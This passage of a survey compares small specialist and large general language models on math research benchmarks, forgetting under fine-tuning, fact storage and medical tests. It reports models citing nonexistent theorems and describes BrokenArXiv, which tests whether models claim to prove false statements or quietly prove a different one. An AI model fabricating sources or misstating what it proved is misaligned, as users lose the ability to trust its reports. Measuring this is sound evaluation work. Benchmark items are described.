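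Gemini 3 Pro was also no longer the leader when the QED-Nano paper appeared in April 2026. GPT-5.5 later scored 98.2% on the same olympiad. No model released before the 2025 olympiad had reached 5% on that year's problems. The olympiad has only six problems and isn't directly comparable with IMO-ProofBench, but large models are now clearly well above the level that QED-Nano approached.

### Questions from new papers

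ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv, MathArena's other two research tests, also take their material from recent papers. For the ArXivMath editions up to June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions from the papers' summaries. Automatic checks added missing assumptions and removed questions that still depended on the paper or whose answer a reader could infer from earlier work. A person then reviewed the rest.

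Since August, GPT-6 Astra has read the papers' summaries and discarded about 95% of the papers. It then writes a question from the full text of each remaining paper and checks the question against the relevant passages. A person reviews the result. One edition costs about $100 in model use and takes a day of human work. In August, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem.

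BrokenArXiv tests whether a model will claim to prove something false. One early question concerns a network of linked light bulbs, all switched on. Pressing a bulb switches it and its neighbours. In some networks, pressing every bulb once is the only way to turn all the lights off. The source paper proves that these are exactly the networks in which every bulb has an even number of neighbours and the number of matchings (sets of links in which no two share a bulb) is odd.

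The false version replaces "matchings" with "perfect matchings", which must include every bulb. A square of four bulbs disproves it. It has seven matchings (the empty one, four single links and two pairs of opposite links), but only two are perfect. Still, pressing every bulb is the only way to turn off its lights. Most models found this counterexample, but Claude Opus 4.6 missed it in three of four attempts.

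The current BrokenArXiv uses mathematicians' claims that new papers have refuted. A model scores three points for identifying the claim as false, two for admitting that it can't prove the claim, one for proving a different statement without saying so, and none for claiming a full proof. A model that always admitted that it couldn't prove the claim would therefore score 66.7%, and no open model scores higher than that.

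Prignano and colleagues provide the best comparison of small models on research questions. They ran the May 2026 edition of ArXivMath on all the models below except GLM 5.2, whose scores come from other sources. The scores are in per cent, with AIME 2026 alongside for contrast:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | ArXivMath, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limite 1B | 1B | 94.01 | 25.08 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 93.85 | 29.77 |
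| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 7B | 69.38 | 18.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 90.42 | 31.64 |
| MUSE-Glimmer-30B | 30B | 93.44 | 28.91 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31B | 89.17 | 35.78 |
| GLM 5.2 | 753B | 99.20 | 56.67 |

Limite trails GLM 5.2 by 5 points on the AIME and by 32 on ArXivMath. Qwen3.5-9B is the best of the small models on research questions, although both smaller specialists beat it on the AIME. Of the two 30B models, Gemma does better on research questions and MUSE-Glimmer does better on the AIME.

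At 32 attempts per question, the published percentages are consistent with a set of 40 questions. With so few questions, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of up to about 7 points, so the order of the small models could be chance. GLM 5.2's 25-point lead over Qwen3.5-9B is too large to be chance. The graders also differed, because Prignano and colleagues had found errors in MathArena's, but those errors can't account for much of the gap. Dekoninck and colleagues later regraded every edition with a new grader, which graded 99.65% of answers correctly.

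The leading models have since moved much further ahead, even though the questions became harder in August. The scores for October 2026 are:

| Model | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 38.3% | 49.7% |

These models can run code while they work, so the October scores aren't directly comparable with the May ones. GPT-6.1 Sol presented a full proof for only 2% of the false September claims, but when Dekoninck and colleagues gave it the true counterparts of those claims, it presented one in 66% of attempts. Its high BrokenArXiv score therefore isn't simply the result of refusing to prove things.

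### What the strongest models did in 2026

Other research-level results suggest the same. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems written by experts for Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 in September and solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

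Dekoninck and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between 28 models' scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and on ArXivMath. If this relationship extends to small models, those that answer a quarter to a third of ArXivMath questions correctly would also be far behind on FrontierMath.

Large models have also solved open problems. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more terms. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, but the proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications. Scott Aaronson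 notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions in Lean.

No small model in these comparisons has done anything similar. The nearest is QED-Nano, which proves olympiad problems that people had already solved.

### Why the gap is wider

A lack of mathematical knowledge probably accounts for part of the gap on research questions. Broadly trained models do relatively better on ArXivMath than contest specialists, which fits the earlier warning from Prignano and colleagues about Limite's knowledge of the literature. The questions include the necessary definitions, and the checks remove questions whose answers follow from earlier work, so recalling a stated result is rarely enough. But a model trained on more of a field's literature is more likely to choose techniques that apply. The models had no internet access during the tests. Letting a small model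 consult papers published before the source paper would help measure how much this knowledge matters.

Models don't always fail for lack of knowledge. On the ArXivMath arrow problem described in the first section, several large models stopped at a network that was too simple and cited nonexistent theorems to support their wrong answer. They needed a better search and more careful checking, but not necessarily more facts.

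The length of an argument matters most in complete proofs. Even a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish fewer than 1% of 500-step arguments without an error. One ArXivLean theorem states that a network built from a group, a kind of algebraic structure, has a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start if the network is connected, large and dense enough. The proof takes up most of a 17-page paper, and no model came close to producing one. Lean's library lacks some of the necessary results, but the models couldn't produce a convincing outline in ordinary language either, so Dekoninck and colleagues mainly blame the proof's depth and length.

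Length is a less convincing explanation for ArXivMath, where a model can find the right answer without proving it. By the end of training, Limite's answers to these questions averaged 68,000 tokens, more than twice as long as on the AIME, but its score had hardly risen since the early stages.

Training aimed at contests has the clearest effect on written proofs. The reviewer who read Qwen3-4B-Thinking's proofs found circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, and attributed them to too much training on final answers. After training on 7,500 example proofs, the same model scored nearly twice as high on IMO-ProofBench. It was evidently large enough to learn much of the skill but had lacked suitable training.

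The evidence that such training would help with research questions is weaker. Dekoninck and colleagues used older papers to create almost 6,000 questions, had a 35B model answer them, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on the results. The small model gained 2.8 points on ArXivMath and 10.6 on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv, with much shorter reasoning on both. The training set was about one two-hundredth the size of the one behind OpenThinker3-7B's contest scores. A much larger set might do more for an 8B model, but the small gain on ArXivMath gives little reason to expect that training alone would close a gap of 25 points.

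## Does the result extend beyond mathematics?

Most subjects need more stored knowledge than contest mathematics does. Xu and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B on programming, science and following instructions as well as on contests. Their science test, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 multiple-choice questions at graduate level. These are the scores in per cent, with those of the other models taken from published results:

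| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Instructions (IFBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3 | 80.2 | 74.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 84.0 | 62.0 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 73.6 | 56.8 | 51.7 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 94.2 | 80.8 | 60.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 87.4 | 70.4 | 91.9 |

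VibeThinker-3B matches DeepSeek V3.2 on the AIME and on this programming test, but in science it is 12 points behind DeepSeek V3.2 and almost 22 behind Gemini 3 Pro. Size explains only part of these gaps. Qwen3.5-4B, a general model of nearly the same size, scores six points higher than VibeThinker-3B in science, and a 14B model comes within a point of DeepSeek V3.2. The science test has 198 questions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the six-point lead is suggestive but not certain.

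Limite 1B is much narrower. Prignano and colleagues warn that it may misread a non-mathematical request or replace it with a superficially related mathematical problem. It never learned many other skills, because they kept non-mathematical text to a minimum in pre-training and gave it little practice in following instructions. They intend it as part of a larger system, in which another program sends mathematical questions to many copies of it at once.

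### What mathematical training does to other skills

Fine-tuning a general model on mathematics can damage its other skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning changes parameters that all of the model's abilities share, but the loss measures only performance on the new material. The loss therefore doesn't penalize an update that improves mathematics but harms translation.

The two kinds of fine-tuning differ in how much they cause. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared them on one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B base model, using only mathematical problems. One copy learned by SFT from a 32B model's correct solutions. The other learned by reinforcement learning (RL) from the final answers alone. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later ran a similar comparison with problems from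 the same collection. The scores are in per cent:

| Test | Base, 2025 | SFT, 2025 | RL, 2025 | Base, 2026 | SFT, 2026 | RL, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |
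| Spotting invented claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 |

SFT on mathematics improved the science score in both experiments but damaged programming and instruction-following. Reinforcement learning did much less harm. In the earlier experiment it raised every score in the table, but in the later one it lowered two of them. It also improved the later model's mathematics far less than SFT did, so it may have done less harm in that experiment partly because it changed the model less.

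The result also depends on the starting model. When Cheng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same mathematical solutions, its GPQA-Diamond score fell from 38.1% to 32.8%, and its programming score fell from 30.5% to 8.9%. The solutions came from a Qwen model, so they probably suited another Qwen model better.

Some of these losses are failures to answer in the required form. A score of exactly zero on HaluEval is hard to explain in any other way, since random answers would do better. Two of Cheng and colleagues' tests compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, so the model writes nothing. On these tests, SFT barely changed the Qwen model's score on healthcare exam questions (36.1% to 36.4%) and raised its score on common sense about time from 50.0% to 66.7%. Gemma lost 5 and 9 points on them, much less than it lost in programming.

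Gains can be misleading for the same reason. On a planning test, Huan and colleagues measured 10.7% for the Qwen base model and 68.6% after SFT. Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same base model and 61.8% after SFT. Most of the 58-point gain in the first experiment therefore probably didn't come from better planning.

Cheng and colleagues explain the difference between the two methods with a simplified model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose it faces a new task and would pick strategy A in 50% of attempts, B in 30% and C in 20%. Its mathematical training involved similar problems that A and B both solve and C doesn't. Reinforcement learning rewards any strategy that works, so in the limit it removes C and keeps the original balance between the others:

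- A: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5%
- B: 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 37.5%

If only B solves the new task, the chance of picking a strategy that works rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only C solves it, the chance falls from 20% to zero. SFT on solutions that always use A would reduce the chance to zero in both cases. Reinforcement learning can therefore help or harm performance in another subject, depending on whether the strategies that work in mathematics also work there. The effect of SFT depends more on the solutions the teacher wrote.

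The measurements only partly fit this account. Across 240 questions with 16 attempts each, reinforcement learning reduced the average number of distinct strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at that question. The base model may have used those strategies too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts.

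In other experiments, SFT also caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but the reason is unsettled. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports dozens of training runs on a 3B Qwen model, in which even small gains in mathematics from SFT came with sharp losses elsewhere. It argues that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes the model's output probabilities less. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), however, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier skill even though its output probabilities had changed more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that a lower learning rate reduces the forgetting from SFT, but that the model then learns the new task less well.

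A more practical remedy is to keep other subjects in the training data. Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to 48,000 mathematical ones. Reinforcement learning on this mixture raised the Qwen model's score on a set of programming contests to 30.2%, compared with 23.6% without the programming problems. Its AIME 2024 score was also higher, at 46.2% compared with 33.1%. VibeThinker-3B was trained on a similar mixture and had a final round of training on instructions. This probably explains why it avoided the losses of Hassid and colleagues' mathematics models, which could hardly program at all.

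### The compression hypothesis

Xu and colleagues explain VibeThinker-3B's uneven scores by arguing that reasoning skills fit into few parameters while facts need many. For example, a model that has stored the method of finding a cycle in the last digits of powers can use it for any power, but knowing when one university was founded doesn't help it date another. The explanation is part of a broader claim they call the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, in which they class all reasoning with checkable answers as compressible and group the ability to deal with rare situations with factual knowledge.

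VibeThinker-3B's scores are weak evidence for the hypothesis. The 14B model's science score shows that a model doesn't need hundreds of billions of parameters to do well on GPQA-Diamond. Mathematical training alone raised the Qwen model's GPQA-Diamond score by up to 15 points, so the test evidently measures reasoning as well as knowledge. A test of factual knowledge alone would give clearer evidence.

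### How many facts fit into 8 billion parameters

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage directly by inventing facts that no model could contain or predict before training. They generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained models from scratch on these biographies and calculated how many bits of this information each model stored.

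One bit records a choice between two equally likely options. The birth dates had 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, so storing one takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16.0 bits. The other details add 7.6 bits for the city, 8.2 for the university, 6.6 for the subject and 8.0 for the employer. The place of work follows from the employer, so it adds no bits. Storing each person's details therefore takes about 47 bits, not counting the name.

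Well-trained models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape. For an 8B model that gives

2 × 8 × 10⁹ = 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes

which is enough for the details of about 340 million such people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. An 8B model should in principle have room for all of it, though this extrapolates from much smaller models.

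Actual models hold far less, for reasons that have to do with training:

- **Repetition.** A model needs to meet a fact about 1,000 times, in varied wording, to store it at 2 bits per parameter. At 100 times the figure is 1 bit, which halves the total for an 8B model to 8 billion bits.
- **Irrelevant text.** When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless, and the model met each useful fact 100 times, it stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. For an 8B model, that would leave 0.4 billion bits. Starting each useful text with a marker, similar to the name of a reliable website, reduced the loss to a factor of two.
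- **Rounding.** Storing each parameter in 8 bits cost nothing, but storing it in 4 bits, which makes a model easier to run on a laptop, cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Facts from a specialist field are usually rare in general text, so an 8B model probably sees too few examples to learn them, even though it has plenty of capacity to store them. That is an argument for specialist training, but facts learned late in training may be of limited use. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), fine-tuning taught Llama models of 1B, 3B and 8B to recite at least 98% of 1,000 new facts, but all three answered only 8% to 18% of questions that required linking those facts.

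Tests on real facts support the hypothesis more strongly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cited earlier, uses 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Recall rises by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, so an 8B model should score about 15.9 × log₁₀(671/8) ≈ 31 points lower than a 671B model. In a mixture-of-experts model, the total number of parameters predicts recall better than the active number, so such a model can store a lot of knowledge while using relatively little compute.

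Writing a reasoning trace adds only about 2 points on these questions, whereas on AIME 2026 the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B scored 25 points higher than the ordinary version. Extra computation evidently can't supply a missing fact, but it can make up for much of the skill a model would need to answer right away.

Looped models provide an even more direct test because they run the same layers several times for each token, which adds computation without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that running the layers four times left fact storage at about 2 bits per parameter. On a hard synthetic arithmetic task in *CHASE* (2026), a four-layer model scored 7.5% when it ran its layers once and 99.4% when it ran them six times. These were very small models on artificial tasks, but the difference is what the hypothesis predicts.

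### Where mathematics needs knowledge

The division is less clear within mathematics. The small models specialized for contests fell far behind on research questions, even though a program can check the answers, which would put these questions in the compressible group. Prignano and colleagues expect Limite to have trouble with formal proofs as well as with the literature. A program can check formal proofs completely, but writing them requires familiarity with a large library of definitions and theorems.

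Models rely on stored methods even for contest problems. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that looks up short solution procedures and adds them to the prompt. This raised OpenThinker3-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 64.7% to 75.8%, a gain of about three problems out of 30, so the model probably had not already stored every useful method. DeepSeek's distilled 8B model gained less than three points from the procedures.

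"Checkable" and "needs few facts" are therefore separate properties, and the hypothesis works better if it relies on the second. It would then predict that a well-trained small model can match a large one on any problem that contains all the information needed to solve it. Two results would count against it:

- **Small models catch up on facts.** If a new 8B model without access to reference material recalled obscure facts as well as a 671B model, knowledge would be compressible after all.
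- **Large models stay ahead on self-contained problems.** If several sizes of model had the same extensive training and the gap on such problems never closed, reasoning would need parameters too.

Some evidence of the second kind already exists. Qwen3.5-27B leads Qwen3.5-9B by 21 points on the Apex Shortlist, whose difficulty probably doesn't come from obscure facts. But Limite nearly matches the 27B model there with only 1 billion parameters, so the 9B model's training may explain the gap more than its size does. A proper test would be to train models from 1B to 70B as intensively as Limite and compare them on new, self-contained problems.

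### Medicine

Medicine is the field with the most evidence on specialist models, and it needs many more facts than mathematics. In 2023 the leading specialist was Google's Med-PaLM 2, a large general model fine-tuned on medical questions. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with a simple prompt containing five examples. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, then raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its parameters. Their method, Medprompt, has three parts:

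1. Find the five practice questions most similar to the test question, and show them to GPT-4 as examples.
2. Include reasoning for each example, which GPT-4 has written itself and which led to the right answer.
3. Ask five times with the answer options in a different order each time, and take the most common answer.

Med-PaLM 2 needed up to 44 calls to the model for one question, so Medprompt also used less computation to answer questions. Medprompt did depend on medical practice questions, so it still used specialist material, though without training the model on it. Both models in the comparison were very large, so the result is weak evidence about small ones.

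*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical models, with 7B to 70B parameters, with the general models they were built from. The researchers chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits the medical model can make the general model look worse than it is. On questions about clinical notes, the medical models did better in 26.7% of comparisons, tied in 16.7% and did worse in 56.7%. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the test's practice questions, the medical models gained an average of only 1.6% on tests of medical knowledge. Most of the medical models had been trained on research papers, and the general models may already have been trained on much of the same text.

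Newer medical models do better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found that the specialists outperformed their general counterparts on nearly everything. On the open-ended tasks, Baichuan-M2, a 32B medical model, finished slightly above Gemini 3 Pro and the much larger GLM 4.7. But the general models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 were well ahead of every specialist. These specialists differ from those in the earlier comparison in both starting model and training, so the cause of the improvement isn't clear.

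In the most recent comparison, *From Small to Large* (November 2026), Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 14 models 3,076 exam questions. Google's small medical model, MedGemma 4B, scored 78.1%, ahead of three of the five small general models, which had between 8 and 284 billion total parameters. MedGemma 27B scored 84.7% and beat two general models with 400 and 675 billion parameters. The best models were still general ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, which both scored 94.7% on MedQA.

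Nananukul and Kejriwal then removed the answer options and had another model judge the written answers. The models' average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, with the largest drops for the two MedGemma models. Their training had evidently helped them recognise right answers more than produce them. Doctors rarely have four options to choose from, so the exam scores overstate what these specialist models can contribute.

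Medical training seems to help small models more than larger ones, though not reliably. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), MedGemma 4B diagnosed patients more accurately than the general Gemma 3 4B in most of the eight specialties, but at 27B the medical version had no advantage in three of them. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) found no consistent benefit from medical training in three pairs of models from 13B to 70B. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an 8B medical version of Llama 3.1 understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it.

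### Finance and chess

At first, finance followed the same pattern as the Medprompt result in medicine, with a stronger general model overtaking a specialist that had cost a great deal to build. In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50B model, on roughly equal parts financial and general text. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, which had no special financial training. GPT-4 did better on most of the tests the two models had in common, including questions that require arithmetic on figures from company reports.

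In 2024, a small network played chess far better than any general language model of the time. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained it to choose moves without searching ahead. It had 270 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as an 8B model, and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. The network learned from 10 million games in which the chess program Stockfish had evaluated the possible moves, so it was also a distilled model, with a teacher that could grade any position automatically.

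### Checkable answers or few facts

Contest mathematics has both cheap checking and a low demand for facts, so it can't show which of them lets small specialists succeed. Other fields separate the two:

| Field | Facts needed | How to check an answer | How small specialists do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | few | compare with a stored answer | level with some models hundreds of times larger |
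| Contest programming | few | run the program on test cases | level on some tests, behind on harder ones |
| Chess | few | have a chess program evaluate the move | grandmaster strength |
| Olympiad proofs in words | few | a person or a large model must read them | close to a 685B model, with many attempts |
| Medical exam questions | many | compare with a stored answer | ahead of some general models, well behind the best |
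| Questions on clinical notes | many | compare with a stored answer | often no better than the general version |

Answers to medical exam questions are as easy to check as answers to AIME problems, but small medical models remain well behind the leaders. Written proofs are hard to check, yet QED-Nano, with 4 billion parameters, still made large gains once its developers had a judge to grade them. A small model's success therefore seems to depend more on the task requiring few facts than on its answers being easy to check. Ease of checking mainly affects the cost of training.

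A small model can still trail larger ones on problems whose answers are easy to test and that require few obscure facts. On OJBench, a harder set of programming problems, VibeThinker-3B scored 38.6%, compared with 48.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 58.8% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The comparison with medicine also isn't entirely fair. Most of Jeong and colleagues' medical models had only trained on more text and examples, without the long reasoning traces and repeated rounds of reinforcement learning used to train VibeThinker-3B. A 3B medical model with that much training might do considerably better on exam questions.

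Giving a small model the facts it lacks is a more direct way to measure how much they matter. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), Google's small Gemma 4 model answered 250 questions on nuclear fusion. Its average mark rose from 34.7 to 48.5 when it could consult the literature, while GPT-5.4 improved little. *NanoKnow* (2026) also found that smaller models gained more when it tested a group of very small models on general questions. A relevant passage multiplied the score of the smallest model in the group by 2.4 and that of the largest by 1.9. Even with the literature, Gemma 4 scored below the four best models on the fusion questions, so missing facts explain much of its deficit but not all of it.
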